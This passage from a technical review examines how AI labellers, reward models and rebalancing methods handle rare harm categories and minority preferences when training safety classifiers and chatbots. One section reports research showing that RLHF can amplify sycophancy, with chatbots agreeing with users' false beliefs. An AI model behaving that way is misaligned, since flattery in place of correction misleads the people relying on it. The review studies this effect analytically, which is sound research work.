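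| Category | GPT-5.4 Mini, paragraph | GPT-5.4 Mini, constitution | GPT-5.4 Nano, paragraph | GPT-5.4 Nano, constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 22.9 | 0.4 | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 7.2 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 |
| Hate speech | 2.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

The study's headline result, the drop from 22.9 to 0.4, is a 57-fold reduction. It is the largest in the table, where most of the others are between about threefold and sevenfold. The exact ratio is also uncertain, because the margin of error on 0.4 is ±0.3. Still, disagreement fell in every comparison, so the longer definitions helped.

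Some of the improvement probably came from labelling fewer conversations as harassment. The constitution requires a real target, hostile intent and targeting behaviour to all be unambiguously present before a model flags a conversation. Harassment makes up about 0.9% of the traffic, so two models that never used the label would agree perfectly and miss every case. A developer worried about a minority category needs to know the models' recall on that category as well as how often they agree.

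#### Agreement and correctness

The Cisco study found high agreement between models alongside low recall. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the first version of the harassment constitution missed 65% of the conversations that people had labelled as harassment. Most of these were requests to invent damaging claims about named politicians, and the constitution had excluded political criticism of public figures. After several rounds of revision, it still missed 48%. Yet three leading models gave the same answer on harassment for about 96% of the HarmBench conversations.

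The human labels also contain errors. Berlin and Swanda reviewed 91 cases in which most of the human annotators disagreed with most of the models, and found two common human errors. Annotators often put a conversation in one category but failed to mark a second that also applied, and they flagged alarming language without checking the rest of the definition. Three of the four annotators also didn't flag roughly 100 requests involving pirated material, although the constitution for non-violent crime explicitly covers piracy.

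On non-violent crime, three models applied the written rules more consistently than three people did. The models failed to agree on 8% of conversations, compared with 30% for the people. For harassment, the difference was only about two conversations out of 392. Models can also apply a rule consistently and still label conversations incorrectly, if the rule leaves out something the developer wanted to catch.

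The models answer a separate yes-or-no question for each category, which should help minority categories because a conversation can count as both fraud and self-harm. However, a model can still answer "no" for the rare category, and the study didn't test self-harm.

### Models with their own definitions

A detailed definition helps only if the model uses it. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* with nine language models and five main datasets of toxic or hateful text, each with its own definition. They first gave a model only the name of the concept, such as "toxic", then added definitions or examples to see whether its mistakes changed.

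Extra information corrected only 34.8% of the original mistakes, and only 20.8% of those a model had made with more than 90% confidence. The counts imply about eight attempts to correct each mistake, but only five of the prompt types gave the model correct information. The 34.8% therefore probably includes attempts with mismatched definitions, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much a good definition can help. Even so, adding the correct definition raised average accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% to 82.0%.

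The researchers also asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how closely the answer matched the dataset's definition. Models whose answers matched more closely tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets. This suggests that a model's prior idea of a concept affects its labels, although the correlation doesn't establish causation.

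The definitions given to the models affected their labels. When the researchers substituted a definition from another dataset, the models marked too few texts under narrow definitions, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many under broad ones, by 9 to 13. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so a developer couldn't use low confidence to detect that a model was applying the wrong definition.

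In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary for general readers, Casanova and colleagues suggest that a model's concept may lean towards the majority interpretation, meaning the most common human understanding of a word, not the largest category in a dataset. Their experiments can't show one harm absorbing another because they used two-way labels. They also used older models and short definitions, and Cisco's results suggest that newer models with longer instructions can do better.

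Training a classifier on constitutional data doesn't necessarily remove what the model had already learned to treat as harmful. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they started from a model that had only been pretrained than from one that already had safety training. They think the earlier safety training conflicted with their definition of harm, for example by treating all discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

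### Whether a fixed constitution stops drift

A fixed constitution prevents drift caused by changes to a category's written definition between rounds, but the labels also depend on the model that applies the definition. Suppose the constitution states that any sign of suicidal intent counts as self-harm, even if the prompt also concerns fraud, and the first labeller applies this rule to 70 of 100 self-harm prompts. Under the same constitution, recall should stay near 70% if the same model keeps labelling, but it could fall if a successor trained on the 30 wrong labels takes over, or rise if a stronger model that hasn't trained on them does.

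Several studies confirm that models interpret the same rules differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge whether responses complied with 56 rules, and for many rules at least one model often disagreed with the others. Guidance on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared disagreement between models with the variation in one model's answers. When the same model applied the same principles again, it favoured the same response about 80% of the time. Different models agreed 73% of the time, even after the researchers had rewritten the principles to be clearer. Changing the model therefore adds disagreement, but much of the disagreement occurs even when a single model repeats the task.

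A developer who only tidies the wording of a constitution could also change some of the labels. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged an AI agent's actions safe in all three runs, but classified the same actions as a copyright violation after the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

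These studies compare different models or different wordings. They don't follow a labeller through repeated rounds of training on its own labels, so the claim that its interpretation would drift is an inference. A developer could test it by having each new model relabel the same prompts under the same constitution, then comparing the results for each category. People would need to check the labels that changed, since a new interpretation may be better than the old one.

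When a model generates the prompts, the developer has to test for drift within each category. A developer who asks for 10% self-harm prompts in every round will get about 10%, even if a new generator applies "self-harm" more narrowly and stops producing prompts about, say, eating disorders. The developer can detect this change by keeping earlier prompts and checking whether the new ones still cover the same situations.

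## Preference labels and minority judgements

In preference data, where each label compares two responses, "minority" can refer to a rare kind of prompt or to a judgement that fewer annotators share. Self-harm prompts are rare in a dataset with 900 comparisons about fraud and 100 about self-harm. A judgement is in the minority when 100 annotators compare two responses to a self-harm prompt and only 40 prefer the first. Annotators may agree completely about a rare prompt or split over a common one, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. Collecting 800 more self-harm comparisons would make those prompts as common as the fraud prompts, but the 40% would still be outvoted.

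### From votes to a trained chatbot

Developers usually train a reward model on the comparisons, which gives each response a score. The standard Bradley–Terry formula links the scores of two responses, *a* for A and *b* for B, to the share of annotators who prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the formula fits best when A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than B. The 40 judgements in favour of B keep the gap small. If the developer first reduces the votes to a hard label by majority, nothing in the data limits the gap. Constitutional AI's feedback stage kept more information than a hard label would by storing the feedback model's probabilities.

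The chatbot then trains to produce responses with high scores. With no restraint it would learn to give A every time, even if annotators had split 51 to 49. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a weight β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the best possible result of this training (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The new probability of a response *y* with score *r*(*y*) is proportional to:

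starting probability of *y* × e^(*r*(*y*) / β)

When A and B are the only options, this becomes:

odds of A = starting odds of A × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one. The trained chatbot therefore gives A about 98% of the time and B about 2%. The table shows how often it gives A under other conditions, with the same 60 to 40 preference for A.

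| Starting probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

In the bottom row, the chatbot trained with β = 1 gives A only 14% of the time, although most annotators preferred it. The distortion therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the majority.

Whether 98 to 2 is a fault depends on the prompt. If A gives correct first-aid instructions and B gives wrong ones, the 40% of annotators who preferred B were mistaken, and a chatbot that gave B 40% of the time would be dangerous. But if A and B are both reasonable replies to someone who mentions self-harm, the chatbot almost never uses an approach that 40% of annotators preferred. Xiao and colleagues likewise aim to preserve the split only for prompts without a single correct answer.

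The same formula explains how a small bias among annotators can grow during training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply it to chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing responses from the starting model have a higher average value of e^(*r*/β) than correcting ones. High scores dominate this average when β is small, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough to make agreement more common.

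They find a similar effect in best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* responses from an unchanged chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score. If A and B are equally likely and A scores higher, the best of four draws is A 94% of the time. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a 51 to 49 preference has the same effect as a 99 to 1 preference.

### Preference collapse and the matching penalty

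Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained chatbot virtually disregards minority preferences. They argue that a better reward model wouldn't prevent it. Even if the scores reproduce the annotators' split exactly, the formula multiplies that split by the starting model's odds, so a starting model that almost never gives B will still almost never give it after training.

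They found such lopsided odds in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated two responses to each prompt, one was often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. Length may be part of the reason, because a model multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which usually makes a longer response much less likely. This weakens the connection with human opinion. A chatbot can also express the same judgement in thousands of wordings, so lopsided odds between two texts don't show that the judgement in the less likely one has disappeared.

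Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with the negative logarithm of the response's own probability, which encourages variety. For two responses, where *p* is the probability of A, training then maximises:

*p* × (*a* − ln *p*) + (1 − *p*) × (*b* − ln(1 − *p*))

This is highest when ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) equals *a* − *b*. When *a* − *b* is 0.405, *p* is 60%, so the chatbot reproduces the 60 to 40 split. The starting model no longer affects the result, and the developer has no weight to tune. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty reproduces the split for every set of scores, apart from versions with extra terms that don't change the outcome.

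The new matching term caused problems with real language because it rewards spreading probability over all texts, and meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones. OPT-1.3B wrote unnatural text, and its perplexity rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The researchers then applied the matching term only to responses to which the starting model gave a high enough probability, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest.

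They tested this version on a public dataset of 112,000 human comparisons and measured the divergence between the chatbot's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. In one setting on Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The best result on OPT-1.3B was a fall in divergence from 1.16 to 0.68. Some gains were smaller, such as a fall from 1.53 to 1.33 on Llama-2-7B with a different β.

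A divergence of 1.57 is still large, about what a chatbot would score if it always chose a response that the reward model preferred only 21% of the time. In the same Llama comparison, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the matching term is meant to make the output more varied. The researchers also compared the chatbot with the reward model, not with the annotators. The mathematics restores the 60 to 40 split, but the experiments don't show that a real chatbot expresses minority judgements more often.

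### Reward models that label their own comparisons

People made all the comparisons discussed so far. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reward models label most of their own training comparisons. They combined eight public datasets, about 700,000 comparisons in all, and hid most of the human labels. Gemma-2B first trained on a quarter of the labels and Llama3-8B on a sixteenth. Each model then chose the better response in every unlabelled pair, and the researchers kept the choices made with at least 80% confidence as hard labels. The model trained again on the human labels and the kept ones, and the cycle ran three times.

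The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses.

| Model and measure | Some human labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, safety | 31.4% | 47.7% | 49.4% | 53.8% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-2B, average | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B, safety | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.8% |
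| Llama3-8B, average | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Safety accuracy rose in every round for both models, which suggests that self-labelling does not necessarily erode performance on harmful content. PairRM, an existing reward model that the researchers retrained only on its own labels, improved from 39.8% to 88.9% on safety but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on a set of difficult chat questions. He and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to response length, because the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench favour longer responses and the difficult ones favour shorter responses.

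Minority judgements could disappear at the labelling step even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose there are 1,600 pairs. Annotators would split 60 to 40 on half of them and 90 to 10 on the rest, so a single vote on each pair would record a minority judgement 25% of the time. People label 400 pairs, and a perfectly calibrated model labels the other 1,200. The model has only 60% confidence on the 600 contested pairs, so it discards them. It keeps the 600 clearer pairs and gives each one the majority's answer. The new training set has 1,000 labels, including 100 minority judgements, all from the human votes, so the minority share falls from 25% to 10%.

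He and colleagues didn't measure this, and RewardBench can't, because it counts only one answer to each question as correct. Their closest evidence is a calibration test on Gemma-2B. After three rounds, the model's stated probabilities matched the human labels better than before, including in the middle of the range. If that also holds for contested pairs, the reward model still gives about 60% to a pair on which people split 60 to 40, so its scores still reflect the minority judgement even though its labels don't. However, the test pools all the comparisons, so overconfidence on some kinds of prompt could cancel out underconfidence on others.

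### Separate scores for each person

Another way to keep minority judgements is to stop combining people's votes. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that scores each response separately for each user, since the same response can be good for one user and bad for another. Each user supplies a few comparisons, and the model adds its own labels to a shared pool of single responses that nobody has rated.

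Labelling single responses requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and pairwise comparisons alone don't provide them. A model might score the better and worse responses to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another prompt at 1 and 0. Both rankings are correct, but the worse response to the first prompt scores far above the better response to the second. PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average of each pair towards zero, which would ideally turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

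PerSPL then uses a separate calibrator for each user to convert scores into probabilities that the user would favour the response. It fits each calibrator only to that user's human comparisons and refits it throughout training. It labels the responses on which the calibrator is confident and ignores the others. At the end of each round it replaces all the old pseudo-labels, and the next reward model starts from random weights. The method used by He and colleagues also kept human labels in every training set, but it accepted the model's own confidence without checking it against those labels. PerSPL's repeated checks against human comparisons should make it harder for overconfidence to build up, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that directly.

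The researchers tested whether the pseudo-labels helped. The table shows accuracy for users whose comparisons were part of the main training. It covers Reddit summaries, with 150 comparisons per user, and HelpSteer2, which has human ratings but simulated users.

| Training data and method | Reddit summaries | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 69.0% | 70.9% |
| With pseudo-labels, no centring | 62.5% | 66.5% |
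| With pseudo-labels and centring | 70.9% | 71.6% |

The model's own labels hurt performance considerably without the centring penalty and improved it slightly with the penalty. PerSPL had the highest average accuracy of the eight methods compared on all four benchmarks. But these results are averaged over users, and the two benchmarks with real users had only about 20 in each group, so they don't show whether people with unusual preferences gained as much as everyone else. Separate scores suit differences in taste better than questions of safety, since a user's wish for self-harm instructions is no reason to provide them.

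### Models that reward themselves

Some developers remove the separate reward model. A self-rewarding language model writes several responses to a prompt, ranks them itself, and trains on its own ranking. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspected that errors in the rankings build up over the rounds. They first fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters on 3,400 human-written examples, then ran two rounds of self-rewarding on 21,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses and paired the ones it ranked best and worst. It then trained on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO, with β = 0.1), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

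The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. In the last row, an external reward model did the ranking with the help of the correct answers.

| Method | Llama-3: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-2: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
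| External ranking | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Llama-2 lost nine points when it ranked its own responses and gained ten when a better judge ranked them, so the self-made labels were almost certainly the cause of the loss. Whether a bias accumulated is less clear. When successive versions of Llama-3 ranked the same responses, they agreed on the best and worst for only 3% of prompts after the first round and 12% after the second. A steadily growing bias should make successive rankings more alike, but such low agreement looks more like unstable guessing.

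CREAM measures how well the current and previous models agree, on a scale from zero to one, and uses that number as a soft label. If the agreement is 0.73, the model trains as if each chosen response had a 73% chance of being better. This keeps the model from becoming certain about doubtful pairs, but because the number is an average over the whole dataset, a pair that splits annotators 60 to 40 gets the same soft label as one on which they all agree. The two models can also agree because they share a bias, although CREAM's rankings were more accurate than the standard method's. Wang and colleagues tested CREAM on questions with known answers and didn't measure minority judgements.

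*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the loop can also end because the chosen and rejected responses become more alike over the rounds. The difference between them supplies the training signal, so the model eventually stops learning. If so, a preference might stop drifting only because the model's responses no longer differ enough to rank.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account, in which repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. They study a simple version where a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. They measure success by how much probability the model puts on its own favourite response, and prove that the influence of a poor start fades exponentially with the number of rounds. A starting model is poor in this sense if it spreads its probability widely, whether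 or not its favourite response is correct.

This kind of success shrinks the share of minority judgements. With their reward and β = 1, the earlier formula squares the odds in each round. The first round turns a 60–40 split into 69–31, as in the earlier sharpening step, the second gives 84–16, and the third gives 96–4. The effect compounds across rounds, unlike the single jump to 98–2 in the earlier example, and it happens without any error in the labels. The calculation assumes that every round reaches its best possible result. It also uses a reward that includes no human judgement, so fresh human comparisons could slow or stop the process.

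### Rare kinds of prompt

Rare kinds of prompt pose a separate problem, and one recent safety study reports results on them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training had been removed. They used DPO on up to about 7,400 comparisons to train the models to prefer safe responses, then tested them on harmful requests from three other datasets.

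Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the requests in these rare categories, compared with 16.5% in the others. The researchers then sorted the comparisons from easy to hard according to whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe response or the unsafe one. They trained in three stages, each gradually introducing harder examples, and used the model from one stage as the reference model for the next. The harmful-response rates fell to 7.5% for the rare categories and 4.4% for the others.

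The rate of harmful responses fell by more percentage points in the rare categories than in the others, but both rates fell by about three quarters. Harmful responses were 1.8 times as common in the rare categories before the change and 1.7 times as common after it, so the new order made the models safer but did little to close the relative gap. The table shows that individual categories varied widely.

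| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
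| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rarest category had no harmful responses, and the category with the highest rate made up more than a tenth of the training data. Some requests are probably easier to recognise as harmful than others, however many examples the model was trained on. To isolate the effect of rarity, the researchers would have to vary one category's share of the training data and keep everything else the same.

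The results show that rarity probably put some harm categories at a disadvantage. They don't show drift over rounds, because no model trained on labels from its predecessor. AI labelling still shaped the data. GPT-4o-mini filtered 92,840 original comparisons and kept the 10,931 that it judged to have a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. It also assigned the harm categories and judged the final responses. On 200 responses that people checked, it made 14 mistakes, 13 of which were calling a harmful response safe. If it made this mistake more often for a rare kind of harm when filtering the comparisons, it would have removed useful examples from a category that already had few. Kumar and colleagues don't report the filter's error rate by category.

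## Rebalancing labels during training

Rebalancing methods are meant to keep common categories from making up too much of the training data. Some keep more of the labels in rare categories, some adjust a model's predictions to match target proportions, and others change how confident the model must be before it assigns a rare label. Each method needs an estimate of how common the categories are or how accurate their labels are, and a bad estimate can make the model worse than it would be with no correction.

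Researchers tested the methods in this section on images, so their value for rare harms is mostly inferred. The closest evidence from safety data comes from da Cruz Filho and colleagues' small guard model, where giving rare categories extra weight nearly tripled the F1 score for self-harm.

### CReST

Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, trained FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, with labels on 10% of the images. On a balanced test set, the model recognised 98.5% of the largest class and 8.4% of the smallest. But when it did put an image in the smallest class, it was right 97.7% of the time. Rare pseudo-labels had low recall and high precision, so Wei and colleagues designed CReST to keep more of them:

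1. Train a model on the labelled and unlabelled images.
2. Use the model to label all the unlabelled images.
3. Keep a set share of each class's pseudo-labels, starting with the most confident, and add them to the labelled data.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set and repeat.

To set the shares, CReST ranks the classes by their number of labelled items and pairs each class with the one at the opposite end of the ranking:

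share kept = (size of the opposite class / size of the largest class)^α

Suppose three classes have 1,000, 100 and 10 items, and α is one third. The largest class is opposite the smallest in the size ranking, so it keeps (10/1,000)^(1/3), or about 22%, of its pseudo-labels. The middle class is its own opposite and keeps (100/1,000)^(1/3), or about 46%. The smallest class keeps 100%. If the model had assigned 1,000, 100 and 10 pseudo-labels, about 215, 46 and 10 would remain, and the ratio of largest to smallest would fall from 100:1 to about 22:1.

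The table shows recall on the balanced test set. CReST+ is a version that also adjusts the model's predictions towards target proportions.

| Method | Largest class | Second largest | Second smallest | Smallest | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 98.7% | 99.5% | 8.9% | 7.2% | 64.9% |
| CReST | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% | 47.9% | 75.0% |
| CReST+ | 93.8% | 97.7% | 60.3% | 70.8% | 79.6% |

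These figures come from one choice of labelled images, but average accuracy also rose in every setting that Wei and colleagues tested with five different choices. Repeated self-labelling can therefore raise minority recall a great deal if the developer controls which labels go back into the training set. When α was set to zero, so that CReST kept every pseudo-label, accuracy didn't improve over the rounds.

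#### When rare labels are imprecise

Keeping every rare label is safe only if most of them are right. The 97.7% figure probably overstates the precision of the pseudo-labels, because the test set had as many images of the smallest class as of any other. In the unlabelled data, that class had only 45 images among about 11,000. FixMatch labelled about ten of them correctly. At the test set's error rate, it would also have given that label to two or three images from other classes, so its precision would be roughly 80%.

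AI labellers of harmful text can do much worse. Precision on the self-labelled hateful memes was about 34% at best, and CReST would keep all of those labels.

When the 1,000-prompt example includes a 5% reverse error, 115 prompts get the self-harm label, and 45 of them are about fraud. Given class sizes of 900 for fraud and 100 for self-harm, CReST keeps all 115 self-harm labels and 48% of the fraud labels. If it picked those fraud labels at random, about 10% of the fraud prompts in the new training set would have the self-harm label, up from 5%.

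A large α can replace the bias toward large classes with a bias toward small ones, even when the labels start out precise. When Wei and colleagues set α to one, recall for the smallest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% between the tenth round and the last, but recall fell sharply in seven of the other nine classes and average accuracy dropped by three points.

### Matching target proportions

Distribution alignment corrects the predictions themselves. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, brought it into modern semi-supervised learning from work of the early 1990s. It multiplies each category's probability by a ratio, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

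adjusted probability ∝ original probability × (target share / average predicted share)

Suppose the target is 90% fraud and 10% self-harm, but the model's predictions have recently averaged 95% and 5%. The method multiplies every fraud probability by about 0.95 and doubles every self-harm probability, then rescales each pair to sum to 100%. A prompt that the model rated 60% fraud and 40% self-harm becomes about 42% fraud and 58% self-harm. Berthelot and colleagues averaged the predictions over the last 128 batches and took the target from the labelled examples.

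CReST+ also flattens the target by raising each share to a power *t* between 0 and 1. At *t* = 0.5, a 90–10 target becomes 75–25. In the first round, *t* = 0.5 gave an accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 70.0% for the true proportions. But keeping *t* at 0.5 brought no gains in later rounds, because the flatter target had added too many wrong labels to the rare classes. CReST+ therefore starts with the true proportions and flattens them gradually.

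#### DARP

Distribution alignment only moves the class totals closer to the target. DARP makes them match it, using a method Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*. They had found that when the largest class was 150 times the size of the smallest, the method MixMatch produced pseudo-labels with a ratio of 1,046 to 1.

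DARP treats the soft labels as a table with one row for each item and one column for each category. Each row must add up to one, and each column must add up to the target number of items. Among all the tables that meet both conditions, DARP looks for the one that minimises:

Σ *w* × KL(new label ‖ original label)

The sum runs over the items, and the weight *w* is one divided by the original label's entropy, so confident labels are harder to change. The program first removes the weakest candidates from each column, then alternately rescales the columns and rows until the totals converge. This took about ten steps.

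DARP works well when the items the model missed are among those it is uncertain about. Suppose the model gives 30 missed self-harm prompts a 1% chance of being self-harm and gives 100 ordinary fraud prompts a 30% chance. To raise the self-harm total, DARP mostly increases the probabilities of the fraud prompts, so the total is correct but comes mostly from prompts that aren't about self-harm.

#### The 2026 proportion loss

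Distribution alignment, DARP and CReST are the background to the method that Akiba and colleagues proposed in 2026. They leave the predictions alone and add a penalty to the training loss when a batch's average prediction differs from the target:

proportion loss = −Σ *q* × ln *p̂*

For each category, *q* is the target share and *p̂* is the average predicted probability over the batch. The penalty is lowest when the two are equal. If the target share for self-harm is 10%, a model could achieve this by giving every prompt a 10% probability of belonging to that category, so the ordinary loss is still needed to train it to identify which prompts do.

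Small batches complicate this because their class proportions vary by chance. In the most imbalanced test, the smallest class made up 0.4% of the images, so a batch of 448 would have about two images from that class on average, and roughly one batch in six would have none. Akiba and colleagues therefore vary the target randomly from batch to batch, by about as much as real batches would vary.

They tested the loss on one dataset, imbalanced CIFAR-10, at four imbalance ratios (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest). The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs.

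| Method | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 80.8% | 78.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| With DARP | 81.3% | 79.1% | 74.3% | 71.0% |
| With CReST+ | 79.6% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| With proportion loss | 81.9% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.8% |

The labelled share rose from 2% to 20% across the columns, which kept the smallest class at nine labelled images. The new loss did best when labels were scarce, while CReST+ was slightly ahead at the two higher ratios. The new loss also added 1.6 to 2.6 points to ReMixMatch, which already uses distribution alignment.

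Akiba and colleagues plot the recall of the pseudo-labels during training. Recall for the smallest class rose well above FixMatch's, and recall for the largest stayed about the same. They give no numbers for either, so the size of the gain for the smallest class is less clear than the modest gain in overall accuracy.

### Thresholds that differ by category

*RBMatch* (2026), a method for finding buildings in images, uses FlexMatch's approach, lowering the threshold for buildings when the model's average confidence in them is low. The accepted labels were still mostly background, so the method also gives building labels more weight in training, but only when the model is confident about them.

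Li and colleagues argue that thresholds should depend on precision, which their method, SEVAL, measures on human-labelled images. The developer picks a target precision, such as 90%. If the labels in a class already meet the target, SEVAL accepts them all. Otherwise it sets the threshold at the confidence level above which about 90% are right. On one version of the imbalanced CIFAR-10, these thresholds raised FixMatch's accuracy from 67.8% to 77.0%, compared with 74.0% for FlexMatch's confidence-based thresholds. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were less than half a point apart.

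Setting thresholds can require little human labelling. SEVAL learned similar thresholds with ten labelled images per class and with 500. But meeting a precision target can leave few examples. If only the most explicit self-harm prompts reach 90%, the threshold removes the indirect ones, and the next model learns a narrower category. *ThreshGuide* (2026), which outlines organs in medical scans, also uses labelled data to set its thresholds, but it balances precision against the number of labels kept, and does so differently for each organ. A developer could similarly accept more errors in a self-harm category to get wider coverage.

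### Logit adjustment and over-correction

Logit adjustment divides each category's probability by that category's share of the training data, then picks the largest result. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, give the general rule:

chosen label = the category with the highest *p* / π^τ

Here *p* is the predicted probability, π is the category's share of the training data, and τ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a classifier rates a prompt 60% fraud and 40% self-harm, and the training data are 90% fraud and 10% self-harm. With τ = 1, fraud scores 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and self-harm scores 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the label changes from fraud to self-harm. Any prompt rated more than 10% self-harm would get that label. With τ = 0.5, the cut-off is 25%.

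The 100 insurance prompts from the earlier example have these probabilities. Logit adjustment labels all of them as self-harm, which finds the 40 that the top-choice rule missed but adds 60 false positives. Across the full set of 1,000 prompts, self-harm recall rises from 60% to 100%, while precision falls from 100% to 62.5% and accuracy from 96% to 94%. The data now appear to contain 160 self-harm prompts, although the true number is 100.

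Menon and colleagues aim to maximise recall averaged over the categories, which the adjustment raises from 80% to 96.7% in the example. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it raised this average from 72.8% to 77.4%, and to 80.9% with the best value of τ. Maximising this average makes sense for a guard model if a missed self-harm prompt is much worse than a false alarm. It makes less sense for labels that will train another model, because the next model learns that all 100 insurance prompts are about self-harm.

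Li and colleagues point out that the right adjustment depends on the class proportions in the data the finished model will handle. A model trained on data that is 90% fraud and tested on equal classes needs the full correction. If 90% of the cases its users send are also fraud, the model is most accurate with no correction. Most of the image studies use balanced test sets, which favour the full correction.

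Logit adjustment also relies on accurate probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) shows that calibration is necessary for unbiased results. If an overconfident classifier rates an insurance prompt 97% fraud and 3% self-harm, fraud still scores higher after the adjustment, at 1.08 to 0.3. This is a risk with AI labels, which made Hakimi and colleagues' classifiers more confident in their mistakes.

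Developers can instead build the adjustment into the training loss. Menon and colleagues warn against also applying it to the finished model's output, which would correct the same imbalance twice. Combining different methods can still help when the first leaves some bias. Wei and colleagues applied logit adjustment after CReST+ and raised accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2% at an imbalance ratio of 100.

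### Where the target proportions come from

Many of these methods assume that the unlabelled data have the same mix of categories as the labelled data. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this assumption "often overly idealistic", especially when developers keep collecting new data.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the wrong target proportions hurt ReMixMatch. They trained it on the same kinds of mismatched data that exposed FixMatch's weakness, with equal classes or a reversed imbalance. One version used the labelled set's proportions as its target, and the other used an estimate of the true proportions, which required ten human-labelled images per class.

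| Method | Equal classes: average recall | Equal classes: geometric mean | Reversed: average recall | Reversed: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 58.8% | 51.0% | 58.8% | 51.0% |
| ReMixMatch, labelled set's proportions | 48.3% | 19.5% | 49.0% | 17.1% |
| ReMixMatch, estimated proportions | 85.0% | 84.3% | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| ReMixMatch with DARP, estimated proportions | 89.7% | 89.4% | 80.1% | 78.5% |

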